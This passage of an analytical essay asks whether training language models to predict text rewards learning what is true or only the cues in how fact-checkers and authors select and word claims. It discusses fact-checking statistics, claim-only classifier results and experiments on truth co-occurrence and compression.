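Whether the model has been trained on the relevant evidence depends on the subject. It can often judge a claim about how something works, because many texts describe the same mechanism. The nutrition of beetroot and the anatomy of the throat, for example, appear in thousands of documents that don't refer to each other. But fact-checkers also rule on whether a mayor said a certain sentence on a certain day, or whether a photograph shows the flood it is said to show. Usually no earlier text contains the answer, so the model can only judge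 by how plausible the story is, and people who invent stories try to make them plausible.

On subjects like these, I(T; V | K) can be large because the truth helps predict the verdict, but the model cannot find out what the truth is. The formula gives the saving available to a predictor that already knows the answer. The actual training pressure comes from the part of that saving the model can obtain by inference from other texts. This pressure should be stronger for medicine, physics and nutrition than for quotations and photographs, even if fact-checkers are equally accurate about all of them.

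The argument also has an unstated premise about gradient descent. Gradient descent works in small steps, and each step has to lower the loss by itself. Linking beetroot's chemistry to the anatomy of the airway may take several operations inside the network, and the first may be useless without the others. Using a surface cue such as "doctors don't want you to know" requires only a link between the phrase and a verdict. A model is therefore likely to learn the cues first, which leaves less to gain from learning anything else.

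### The corrector's belief comes between the truth and the verdict

A fact can affect what someone writes only by affecting the people who write and edit the text. Beetroot juice has no influence on a fact-check except through what the fact-checker comes to believe about it. In technical terms, the corrector's belief screens off the truth from the verdict: for a predictor that already knows the belief, the truth carries no further information about what the verdict will be. With B for the corrector's belief,

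I(T; V | B, K) = 0

The truth affects what a correction says only through the person who writes it, whether she is right or wrong and whether or not she writes what she thinks. If she lies, her reasons for lying also affect what it says.

In the invented example, suppose that correctors always print what they believe, so that a wrong verdict is an honest mistake. A model that knew what the corrector believed could predict the verdict with certainty, which would save 0.786 bits beyond the cue, compared with 0.317 for knowing the truth. The difference of 0.469 bits comes from the correctors' mistakes. After learning to judge the claims, the model could lower its loss further only by learning when the correctors go wrong, for example that one of them judges herbal medicine too favorably.

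Training therefore rewards the model for correctly predicting what the corrector believes, and knowing the truth helps only when it improves that prediction. Often the model can tell what the corrector believes without knowing the truth. A headline such as "No, beetroot won't stop you snoring" reveals the belief before the article begins. A columnist who has rejected every home remedy for ten years will probably reject the next one, and the model can predict this without knowing anything about the remedy. A mocking tone or a reference to "so-called experts" can reveal the writer's view just as clearly.

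When a text doesn't reveal its author's belief until late, as in many replication reports, the model has to work out what the author concluded after examining the evidence. If the author is competent and the evidence is good, the best estimate of what the author believes will be close to the best estimate of what is true. The model might use the same internal process to make both estimates.

The two estimates differ when the model and the corrector have different evidence. A fact-checker who looked into the dangers of ecstasy after *Science* had published the monkey study, but before the retraction, might well have rated the claim that a common dose damages neurons as supported. If a model had somehow estimated that the mix-up was likely, it would have predicted her rating less accurately by relying on that estimate than by relying on her belief. To predict well, it would have had to represent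 her belief separately from its own estimate.

A model may have a better estimate of what is true than the person writing a correction. This raises its prediction loss on the correction only if the model uses its own estimate, rather than the corrector's, to predict the verdict. The better estimate doesn't lower the loss on that passage, but it may lower the loss on others, such as a later retraction notice or a textbook written after the mistake came to light.

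### Simulated people or a shared reality

In an online discussion of label-free methods, which try to get true and false labels out of a model without human-labelled examples, one commenter argued that a base model has no knowledge of its own to extract. It learns to imitate the processes by which people produce text, so a researcher who looks inside it will find only simulations of people. The closest thing to the model's own knowledge would be a kind of average of everybody's opinion on a subject, weighted by the evidence, which the model then adjusts to suit the biases of whoever is writing. The commenter guessed that the model forms this average about halfway through its layers and adjusts it afterwards.

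The commenter used "people" broadly, to include several authors working with editors and reviewers, the community that keeps revising a Wikipedia page, and fictional characters as their authors portray them. The commenter accepted that later training might give an assistant something more like its own knowledge, but did not accept that a base model would have any knowledge of its own.

Another participant objected that recognizing when a character makes a false claim would help a base model predict such claims in future. The first commenter asked what "false" meant here. They agreed if it meant "contrary to the weighted average of human opinion", but if it meant "contrary to the facts, where these differ from the average", they could not see how the model could detect this, since it has only its training text and whatever it can infer from it.

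A third commenter replied that a concept of reality would help a model predict text, even though people wrote all of it, because reality persists whatever people think of it. The commenter gave the example of a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children all say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen, not knowing that their father has already eaten them. The children then go into the kitchen. A model that continued the story from the children's average opinion would have them find cookies. A good model predicts that they will find none and then change their minds. GPT-4 continued the story this way.

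The reply also appealed to simplicity. It is easier for a language model to keep one model of reality and store everything else as small departures from it than to learn separate rules for each storyteller, genre and character, which would also predict badly. Readers of fantasy novels similarly assume that water is wet and fire burns unless the author tells them otherwise. If every fantasy world differed from ours in every respect, readers would need long training before they could follow a book.

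The first commenter then withdrew the word "average". They now said that a large enough model, given enough evidence in the training text, could learn a fact that helped it predict tokens, even if no human had discovered it. They still doubted that researchers could tell such facts apart from widely shared beliefs. A model must also learn Catholic doctrine and the habits of vampires to predict the texts where they matter, and it might store these much as it stores chemistry.

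The two sides ended closer than they began, and I think the concession was right. An author who reports a measurement copies a number that an instrument produced. To predict that number, a model has to predict the instrument's reading, and knowing the author's personality helps very little with that. A full simulation of how people produce scientific text would therefore have to include the things they measure. *Quick thoughts on language models* makes a similar argument: very diverse processes produced the text on the internet, so a model that predicts it could come to represent much of the world's causal structure. The post adds that perfect prediction would require abilities far beyond any human's.

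The cookie story supports a narrower conclusion, though, because the narrator tells the reader that the cookies are gone. The model has to remember that fact and keep it separate from what the children believe. When scientists disagree about a drug, nobody states the facts in advance. A model can be very good at telling a story's facts from its characters' beliefs and still be unable to discover facts that no author has supplied.

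The argument that one reality is simpler than many opinions can be checked with the earlier numbers. Suppose five correctors independently examine the same claim, each with the same error rates as before. A model that predicts each verdict separately has an average loss of 0.925 bits per verdict, or 4.62 bits in all. A model that assumes one hidden fact behind all five can use the early verdicts to better predict the later ones, and its total loss falls to 3.19 bits. The hidden fact is a latent variable, something that nobody observes directly but that helps to predict what they do observe. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a coin's bias, which a person can't see but estimates to predict the next toss. They would be surprised if language models used no latent variables, but they leave open whether those variables amount to a model of the world.

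The saving of 1.4 bits shows that the model gains from some hidden variable that the verdicts share, but not that this variable is truth. If all five correctors had copied from one article, their verdicts would agree even more closely, and the best hidden variable would be what was written in that article. Copying is also why writers who repeated the decimal-point story agreed with one another for decades. A variable for what people in the field accept would also save bits wherever verdicts agree, at least until those people changed their minds.

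Changes of opinion are the best evidence for the view that predicting text rewards knowledge of a shared reality. Most geologists once rejected the idea that continents move, and most accepted it after surveys of the ocean floor in the 1950s and 1960s. A model that had learned only the opinion of the 1930s would have predicted that geologists would keep rejecting the idea, while one that took account of the matching fossils and coastlines might have given the change a higher probability. However, developers don't usually present training text in order of date, so a model may be trained on a modern geology textbook before a paper from 1930. It can then predict both texts from what it has learned about which view people held in which decade. Training rewards a model for working out from the evidence that an accepted view is wrong only if the model hasn't yet been trained on text that reveals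 the outcome.

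## The alternative: learning which claims get contradicted

A model can predict many verdicts from the habits of the people who write them. Fact-checkers look for claims that seem doubtful, and they publish far more debunkings than confirmations.

### What fact-checkers choose to check

Fact-checkers rarely publish a verdict of "true". Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, collected 118,112 claims that 39 fact-checking organisations had examined in English since 1995. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, counted the verdicts in this collection and found that 8% were "true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of true verdicts was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

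People doubt true claims much more often than these figures suggest. Users of the social network X can ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. Wack and Warren sampled such requests from the first two months of 2026. Of the 19,042 posts in the sample that Grok had called either true or false, it had called 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system that judged a sample of the posts agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. One organisation in the collection, Wisconsin Watch, also answers readers' questions, and 73.7% of its verdicts are "true". The low share of "true" verdicts elsewhere therefore probably reflects how organisations choose claims more than what people are unsure about.

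Fact-checkers also leave many false claims alone. This is hard to study from their archives, which contain only the claims they chose. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) started instead from 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories about the 2022 midterm elections in the United States. Fact-checkers had addressed 63 of them, or 47%. They had covered all nine stories about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about obstacles to voting. How fast a story spread made little difference to whether they covered it. Training text containing these fact-checks would contradict every story about improbable results but few of those about obstacles to voting, although none of the stories had good support.

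The subject of a fact-check sometimes nearly determines its verdict. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary et al., 2026) examines 112 articles by the British charity Full Fact about material that someone might have made or altered with AI. In all 112 cases, the material turned out to be false in some way. Once such an article has raised the possibility of AI, a model can predict the verdict with very little other information.

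### How far fact-checkers agree

If two organisations independently check the same claim and reach the same verdict, they may agree because the verdict is correct. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared the American organisations Snopes and PolitiFact over more than six years, and only 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims matched a PolitiFact claim. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker had both checked only one statement in ten.

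Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 matching claims. Lee and colleagues read the other 228 and attributed most of the differences to the rating scales, differences in emphasis or slightly different claims. They found only one real contradiction. In a typical case, Snopes rated "False" a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. PolitiFact agreed that members' salaries had not changed since 2009, but chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up. To predict both labels, a model would have to learn each organisation's rating habits as well as the facts about congressional pay.

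This agreement fits the view that verdicts follow the truth, but professionals agree much less when somebody else picks the claims. Wack and Warren report that Renault and colleagues hired three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts that X users had questioned, and that the three agreed only 59.3% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different scales and counted agreement differently. Even so, organisations probably agree so often partly because they prefer claims with a clear answer. Lim's comparison also suggests this, since the two organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in between. Obvious falsehoods are also the claims that a model can most easily recognise by their type.

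### How selection makes topic, speaker and wording predictive

The way fact-checkers choose claims can make a feature unrelated to truth a good predictor of their verdicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all health claims and half of all sports claims are false. Fact-checkers examine 10% of the false claims on both subjects. They examine 5% of the true sports claims but only 1% of the true health claims, because their readers worry more about quack cures than about wrongly doubted medicine. For every 1,000 claims on each subject, they publish verdicts on 50 false and 5 true health claims, and on 50 false and 25 true sports claims. A model trained on their articles would learn that 91% of health claims and 67% of sports claims are false, when the actual rate is 50% for both.

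Real topics may not differ much in reliability either, at least among claims that people doubt. In Wack and Warren's sample from X, the share of posts that Grok judged true ranged only from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. If verdicts in an archive vary much more by topic, selection is a likely reason.

The same thing can happen with speakers. If fact-checkers examine everything one politician says but only the most outrageous remarks of another, the second politician's name will predict "false" more strongly, even if the two are equally honest. The contrast between Wisconsin Watch and the median organisation shows that the publisher's name is also a strong cue. Wording predicts the verdict when fact-checkers choose claims because they sound like rumours, or when they summarise a claim in terms that hint at the problem.

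These regularities can mislead a model outside the archive. A program that always answered "false" would have disagreed with Grok on about half of the posts that X users questioned. But when a model trains on the archive, it gains little from learning more than the cues. At an organisation where 1.1% of verdicts are "true", even perfect knowledge could reduce its loss by less than 0.1 bits per verdict.

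### Classifiers that never read the evidence

Research on automated fact-checking shows how well a program can judge claims from cues alone. Researchers train a classifier, a program that assigns labels, to read a claim with some evidence and decide whether the evidence supports it. To test whether the task requires the evidence, they can train another classifier on the claims alone.

FEVER is a popular dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, each labelled by whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or doesn't settle the matter. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to predict these labels from the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. A leading system that also read the evidence scored only about 8 percentage points higher than BERT.

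Many of the claims contained phrases that predicted their labels. Annotators had produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training set, 83% of the claims containing "did not" were labeled "refutes", as were 87% of those with "refused to" and 86% of those with "only ever". A classifier could learn to rely on these phrases without learning anything about the people and places in the claims.

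BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, however, so it might have already learned some of the answers. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice, once starting with word representations learned from a large body of text, which contain some knowledge of the world, and once starting with random ones. The first version scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%. Knowledge in the word representations therefore added about 3 points, but the version without it still scored almost 21 points above the baseline.

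They also built a test in which a claim's wording gave no clue to whether it was supported or refuted. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair describing the opposite situation, then also paired each claim with the other's evidence, so that every claim appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with evidence that refuted it. A version of BERT that read the evidence scored 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted pairs but only 58.3% on the new test, where guessing would score 50%. The model still relied on the wording of the claim even when it had the evidence.

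But a model could fail this test by relying on either cues in the wording or its knowledge of the truth. In one item, the claim that Aristotle spent time in Athens comes with invented evidence that he never went there, so the correct label is "refutes". A model that relied on what it knew about Aristotle would get this wrong. The comparison with random word representations is better evidence that performance on FEVER came mostly from cues.

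Classifiers can predict labels from the claim alone in other datasets too, even though FEVER's pattern of negations comes from how its annotators worked and would not be expected in a newspaper's fact-checks. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) found the problem in two collections of naturally occurring claims, but judged it worse in FEVER. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), claim-only classifiers scored well above chance on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, probably because of how experts had written the false ones.

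Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, used four datasets to compare several methods that label claims without seeing evidence. The simplest counted the words in each claim and learned which words went with which label. They also tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, a family of language models from 2024, without evidence or labelled examples. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

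| Dataset | Random guessing | Word counts | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims from the open web) | 27.9 | 55.2 | 31.0 | 64.0 |
| SciFact (biomedical claims) | 33.4 | 42.7 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| ClimateCheck (climate claims on social media) | 34.9 | 60.2 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| ClimateFEVER (climate claims, checked against Wikipedia) | 24.2 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 24.0 |

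Part of the advantage of counting words comes from learning which label is most common. On a score that gives every label equal weight, the method still beat random guessing, by margins ranging from 6.5 points on SciFact to 26.7 on ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck it also beat the strongest systems that searched for evidence, largely because their searches found misleading documents. Usmanova and colleagues take this as a sign that wording and labels are strongly linked in that dataset. They also warn that annotators often disagreed about the right label, so small differences between methods mean little.

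A program that only counts words has no information about whether the climate is warming, so its 60% result shows how well a model can do from the contradiction pattern alone in a favourable case. The same program is much less useful on SciFact, where experts wrote the claims and the labels are well balanced. How much a model can gain from learning what is true, beyond learning the pattern, therefore depends heavily on the source of the claims.

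### When the topic, tone or date changes

A classifier that relies on cues should fail when the cues change. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with several kinds of cue. In one experiment, a language model rewrote true and false items in a formal or informal tone while keeping their content. The training set paired false items with one tone and true items with the other, and the test set reversed the pairing. A classifier built on DeBERTa, a successor of BERT, averaged 80.2% on the original items across 16 datasets, but only 6.7% on the reversed ones. Guessing would have been right far more often, so the classifier must have learned mainly to recognise the tone.

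When Wan and colleagues reversed the link between topic and truth, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 35.1% on one dataset, but only from 100% to 94.3% on another that used PolitiFact's verdicts. Some text evidently contains enough other clues to make up for a misleading topic, though those clues may have nothing to do with truth.

The change of tone hardly affected the accuracy of two larger language models that Wan and colleagues simply asked for a verdict. One went from 53.9% to 54.3% and the other from 58.8% to 56.4%. This is unsurprising, because nobody had trained them on the misleading pairing. They also weren't very accurate to begin with.

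Claims can also become true or false over time. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. In FEVER's training set, 88% of the claims containing "failed to" had the label "refutes". A classifier that relied on this phrase would have labelled the claim false all along, which was wrong before her win and right afterwards only by accident. A model trained only on results up to 2018 would have labelled the claim true even after she won.

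Fact-checkers also change which claims they check. A fact-checker that starts answering readers' questions will publish more true verdicts than a model trained on its archive would predict. When a new disease appears, fact-checkers may begin with the most absurd cures and only later turn to claims on which doctors disagree. A model that has learned the early pattern would keep predicting "false" when the evidence is mixed.

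### Most repetitions go uncorrected

All these classifiers learned from text in which someone had given a verdict. But most text that repeats a mistaken claim doesn't correct it, as Letrud and Hernes found with scientific myths.

Failed replications have a similarly small effect on what scientists write. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* describes a 2021 study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy of papers that large projects had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap remained after the projects published their results. Only 12% of the later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

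Even if a model has learned with certainty that one of these findings failed to replicate, it should assign only about a 12% probability to a new paper that cites the finding mentioning the failure. Having learned of the failure helps the model avoid setting that probability to zero, but the benefit is limited because most authors don't mention it. Learning which authors and journals mention failed replications would improve the model's predictions more.

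Wikipedia is another possible source of corrections, because any reader can edit it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the edit histories of 900 English articles. Of these, 336 mentioned the retraction in the main text from the start. The other 845 needed attention, because editors had added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 after it without a warning.

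By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 and added a visible warning to 103. The other 278 were still there without one. The median time to a correction was 3.68 years, and ranged by field from about 228 days in the physical sciences to more than seven years in the life sciences. Papers with more academic citations took longer to correct. Shi and colleagues did not count notes in the reference list, which a bot often adds, so a model that reads the whole page may see more warnings than were counted.

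The most common fix was to delete the citation, which leaves no correction on the new page for a model to learn from. Older snapshots of the web may still include the page citing the retracted paper. Only about half of the retractions behind the problem citations involved fraud, error or unreliable results, so many of the unmarked citations may support claims that are true. But where the claim is false, the training text will usually include several versions of the page with the mistake and few, if any, with the correction.

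Corrections are also rare on social media. In Wack, Duskin and Hodel's study of election rumours, posts with links to fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation. Some users denied the rumours without linking to a fact-check, so the share of posts that disagreed was higher. On average, 79% of the misleading posts about a rumour had appeared before the fact-check came out.

Each paper that states a mistaken figure as fact also trains the model to predict that figure in similar contexts. If a hundred papers copy the figure and one corrects it, most of this training favours the error. A large model can learn that the figure is repeated in ordinary papers and corrected in a certain kind of article. It would then predict both kinds of text well without having to determine which is right.

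### What truth can still add

The success of cues doesn't rule out a role for truth, because a model that can judge the claims can still predict better than an imperfect cue alone would allow. This also applies to cues that arise from how claims are selected. If a check comes from Wisconsin Watch, "true" is the better guess, but the source doesn't show which quarter of the claims will get some other verdict.

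Selection can even make knowing the truth useful earlier in the text, for predicting the claim itself. If a columnist draws on a pool of claims, half of them true, and prints only the false ones, the verdict is certain, so knowing the truth can't help a model predict it. But a model that can tell which claims in the pool are false can rule out the other half before the claim appears, which saves up to one bit in predicting its words. Here too, the model can get part of the saving more easily by expecting claims that sound like rumours.

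Larger models seem to draw on more than the cues in a particular dataset. In Usmanova and colleagues' comparison, the larger Llama model labelled 64% of the AVeriTeC claims correctly without evidence, against 31% for the smaller one. It also beat every claim-only classifier the researchers had trained on AVeriTeC itself. Adding evidence from a search improved the smaller model by 21.6 points and the larger one by only 6.8, as expected if the larger one had already learned some of what the search found. But the larger model did much worse than the smaller one on ClimateFEVER, so the AVeriTeC result may not generalise.

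Other work also finds that models can judge many claims without looking anything up. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports this for claims in general, and adds that accuracy is affected by how further evidence is presented. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested several ways of getting a judgement from what a model has stored. One of the simplest measures how unlikely a claim's wording is according to the model. On a scale where a perfect ranking of claims scores 100, this method averaged 66.6 for one model across nine datasets, compared with 76.5 when the model was given retrieved documents. The method scored 91.6 on simple claims about cities but only 55.0 on a multilingual collection of fact-checks.

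These results are compatible with a model that uses cues and knowledge together, but they don't show that the knowledge goes beyond what people have already written. The larger Llama model may have inferred some answers from related facts, but it may also have been trained on the original fact-checks, or have learned better than the smaller model which kinds of claims fact-checkers reject. Surprise is ambiguous in the same way, since a false statement about a city may surprise a model because it has learned where the city is, or because almost nobody has written that sentence.

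## Experiments with training text that contradicts itself

What people usually write about a city on the web is nearly always true. Researchers who write the training text themselves can separate what is true from what is common, because they decide which statements are true, how often other statements contradict them, and whether the contradictions follow a rule. The two studies most relevant to this question trained networks on a mix of right and wrong answers, mostly without indicating which were which.

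### True statements that appear together

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. In the researchers' artificial language, each text has four tokens (subject, attribute, subject, attribute). Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

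Let A be the number of possible attributes. By the time the network has to predict the last token, it has read the second subject and, if it has memorised the language, it knows that subject's usual attribute. A network that ignores the first pair can do no better than these probabilities:

p(usual attribute) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

p(any other attribute) = (1 − ρ)/A

A network can do better by using the first pair to classify the text as correct or garbled. It can then assign all its probability to the usual attribute in a correct text and spread it evenly over all A attributes in a garbled one. Its loss is zero on correct texts and log₂ A bits on garbled ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) log₂ A.

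As A grows, the difference between the two losses approaches the binary entropy H₂(ρ), because the last token nearly always reveals which kind of text it belongs to. One network has already identified the kind of text from the first pair, but the other hasn't, so its loss on the last token includes an extra H₂(ρ) bits for that information.

The main experiment used 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, which gives a saving of 0.080 bits per text. Most of this saving comes from the 1% of texts that are garbled. A network that always predicts the usual attribute gives each of the others a probability of about 0.00002, so its loss is 15.6 bits when one of them appears. A network that detects that the text is garbled has a loss of only 9 bits.

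The network learned in two phases. It memorised the pairs within the first 1,000 batches, and gave the usual attribute a probability near 1 even in garbled texts. A simple classifier could not tell correct texts from garbled ones from the network's internal state until after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network began to give the usual attribute a lower probability after a garbled first pair. This order makes sense because the network has to learn the usual attribute before it can distinguish an unusual one.

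The second phase came later when the truth rate ρ was higher, but it still occurred at ρ = 0.999. When every text was correct, the fully trained networks never reached the second phase, so they needed some errors in the training text to develop a signal for errors.

### How normalisation produces a truth direction

The classifier worked because the network had formed a linear truth direction. A network's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A linear truth direction is a direction in that space along which correct texts fall on one side of a threshold and garbled texts on the other.

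It isn't obvious how a one-layer network could produce such a direction. The layer mostly adds a contribution from the subject to one from the attribute, and a sum can't separate correct pairs from wrong ones. Suppose each word has a score and the network adds the scores. The totals for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" then add up to the same number as the totals for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", because the same four words occur in both. So no threshold can have both correct pairs above it and both wrong pairs below it.

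The network solves this by making the contributions of a correct pair largely cancel. A subject adds its usual attribute and an attribute subtracts itself, and the network does something similar with the subjects. The vector that remains is therefore shorter after "France, Paris" than after "France, Rome".

Normalisation, a standard step in language models, then divides the arrow by its length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one position in the list holds the value 1 for every text before this step. After a correct pair, all the other values cancel, so the arrow has length 1 and the value at that position stays at 1. After a wrong pair, four other values of size 1 remain, so the length is √5 and the value at that position falls to 0.45. A threshold at 0.7 now separates correct pairs from wrong ones. The same division enlarges the network's prediction for the second subject after a correct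 pair and shrinks it after a wrong one, which is how the network adjusts its confidence.

The signal therefore compares the network's recent input with what the network has memorized, which in this language is whichever attribute appeared most often.

### From the artificial language to real models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small networks on ordinary English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims such as where a person works. They paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false, again with a truth rate of 0.99, and the same two phases appeared. But each network learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment didn't test whether a signal learned from workplaces would also work for birthplaces.

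They then tested Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on real text. The model had to complete a sentence about which language somebody speaks. The probability it gave the right answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state along the direction that separates true sentences from false ones, that probability tended to rise again, even after false sentences. This is good evidence that a model trained on real text carries such a signal and uses it to predict what sort of text will follow.

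How real models acquire the signal is less clear. Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies saved during training, over which the share of test facts the model could complete rose from zero to 87.5%. Over the same period, a classifier that used the model's internal state to judge whether the preceding statements were true improved from no better than guessing to a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two increased together, whereas the artificial networks finished memorising first. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation created the signal in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. Their mechanism is one way a truth-like signal can arise, and larger models probably have others.

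### What "certainly false" means in the labelled articles

Errors cluster in the artificial language by design, and the evidence that they also cluster in real writing comes from one collection of labelled articles. In those articles, 2.09% of event mentions are labelled "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article both have that label 0.09% of the time, compared with the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that false assertions tend to appear in the same articles.

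The labels in *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate. Annotators judged each event from the article alone, without using outside knowledge. They labelled an event "certainly false" when the article presented it as something that certainly did not happen, and they marked the words that conveyed this. If an accurate article says that a storm never reached the coast, the storm's arrival is "certainly false" although the sentence is true. A battle that never took place is "certainly true" if an article reports it as fact.

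The articles that Ravfogel and colleagues call news stories are actually introductions from English Wikipedia articles about events. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected them for the dataset described in *MAVEN*. About a third concern military conflicts, and others cover hurricanes, terrorist attacks and concert tours. The introductions contain few plain falsehoods, but they often mention things that didn't happen. For example, an article about a cancelled tour may list several concerts that never took place.

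The data therefore show that denials cluster. For corrective text, this counts against the view that corrections teach a model what is true. In a list of common misconceptions, nearly every entry denies something and nearly every sentence is true. A model that reads one denial there should expect more, and it can do so by tracking what the page denies without tracking what is false.

The clustering is also weak. The published figures imply that knowing whether one event carries the label reduces uncertainty about the label of another event in the same article by about 0.0003 bits. If the labels had agreed perfectly within each article, as truth does in the artificial language, the reduction at the same error rate would have been about 0.15 bits, or 500 times as much. An article has about 24 such mentions on average, so a model can gather more evidence as it reads, but the regularity is still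 much weaker in these articles than in the artificial language.

None of this refutes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Websites that promote one conspiracy theory often promote others, and a model could learn from that pattern. But annotators would have to check the claims in each article against outside evidence to measure the effect.

### Random errors and a consistent wrong rule

The wrong attributes in Ravfogel and colleagues' language are random, so no single wrong answer occurs often enough to compete with the right one. If the garbled texts instead always paired France with Rome and Italy with Paris, and made up half of the corpus, the first pair in a text would still reveal which kind of text it was, and using it would still save one bit in predicting the second. But the network would then have learned two consistent sets of pairings, and nothing in the text would show which set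 was true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested a similar case by training small networks, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, on worked solutions to problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. In the main corpus, each problem appears twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. The current version of the paper is titled *Truth as a Compression Artifact* and withdraws several claims made in the first.

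In one condition, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as a changed sign or coefficient at some step. In the other, they follow a consistent wrong rule for each type of problem. One rule multiplies a by b − 1 instead of b, so 10 × 5 always comes to 40.

The comparison is based on the idea that prediction and compression are equivalent. A network can produce every right answer from one stored rule, but it has to store random errors one by one. This might give right answers an advantage even when they are no more common than wrong ones. If the errors follow a consistent rule, that rule is as easy to store as the right one, so the advantage should disappear.

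Krestnikov measures a network's preference for right answers by comparing the probability it gives the right answer to a new problem with the total probability it gives the possible wrong answers. If the right answer gets 50% of the combined probability, the network has no preference. Right answers had a modest advantage over random errors, getting a 59.0% share of the probability from the network with 86 million parameters. They had no advantage over the consistent false rule, getting between 46.7% and 49.3% from the networks on problems where both solutions had the same length.

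Right and wrong solutions are equally common in the corpus, so a perfect predictor would give the right answer exactly 50% of the time, not 59.0%. Compared with an even split, a 59% share adds about 0.024 bits of loss per answer, so prediction loss pushes the network slightly back towards 50%. The network has probably learned the right rule better than it has learned the spread of possible errors. If so, longer training might shrink the advantage.

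### Why comparing pairs overstates the effect

The first version of the study reported a much larger effect. Its test paired a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and measured how often the network gave the right one the higher probability. When the training text contained random errors and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the smallest network did so in 83% of pairs.

The trouble is that a problem can have many wrong answers. Suppose a network is neutral between right and wrong, giving 50% probability to the right answer and splitting the other 50% evenly among eight wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets 6.25%, so the right answer is the more likely one in every pair. That would still be true if its probability fell to 20%, because each wrong answer would have only 10%.

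*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had described a related problem in multiple-choice tests. When an answer can take several forms, such as "computer" and "PC", a model divides its probability among them, so each form looks less likely than the idea they share. This makes a correct answer look too unlikely in those tests, but in Krestnikov's it makes the wrong answers look too unlikely, because the test compares the right answer with only one of them.

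On the main corpus, the largest network favoured the right answer in 87.4% of pairs but assigned it only 59.0% of the probability. At 3.5 million parameters, the network favoured the right answer in about two-thirds of pairs but assigned it only about an eighth of the probability, a gap of 53 percentage points. Krestnikov now regards the effect as established only at 86 million parameters, on two corpora, and says that the uncontrolled comparisons overstate the excess above chance by a factor of three to four.

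Adding up the probabilities of the wrong answers can make a good network look bad. Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, where each name had an average of 2,764 possible wrong replacements. A network trained only on unaltered paragraphs should have given nearly all its probability to the original name. By this measure, it gave the original name between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the tiny probabilities of thousands of wrong names added up to a large one. The measure is reliable only when the list of wrong answers is fairly short.

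When the large networks wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 79.5% of the differentiation problems and 70.4% of the factoring problems right. Those trained with the consistent wrong rule got 56.5% and 38.3%. The difference is large, but a network that always writes the most probable answer will favour the right one over many competing errors, for the same reason that the pair test does.

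The splitting of probability also explains the results of an experiment in which Krestnikov replaced the single wrong rule with a pool of wrong rules and picked one at random for each problem. The smallest network favoured the right answer in 46.6% of pairs with one wrong rule, 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. With two wrong rules, a network with no preference for the right rule would give it half the probability and each wrong rule a quarter, so it would favour the right answer anyway. The experiment once looked like strong support for the compression account, but Krestnikov now treats it as a negative control, which shows how large an apparent effect the scoring alone can produce.

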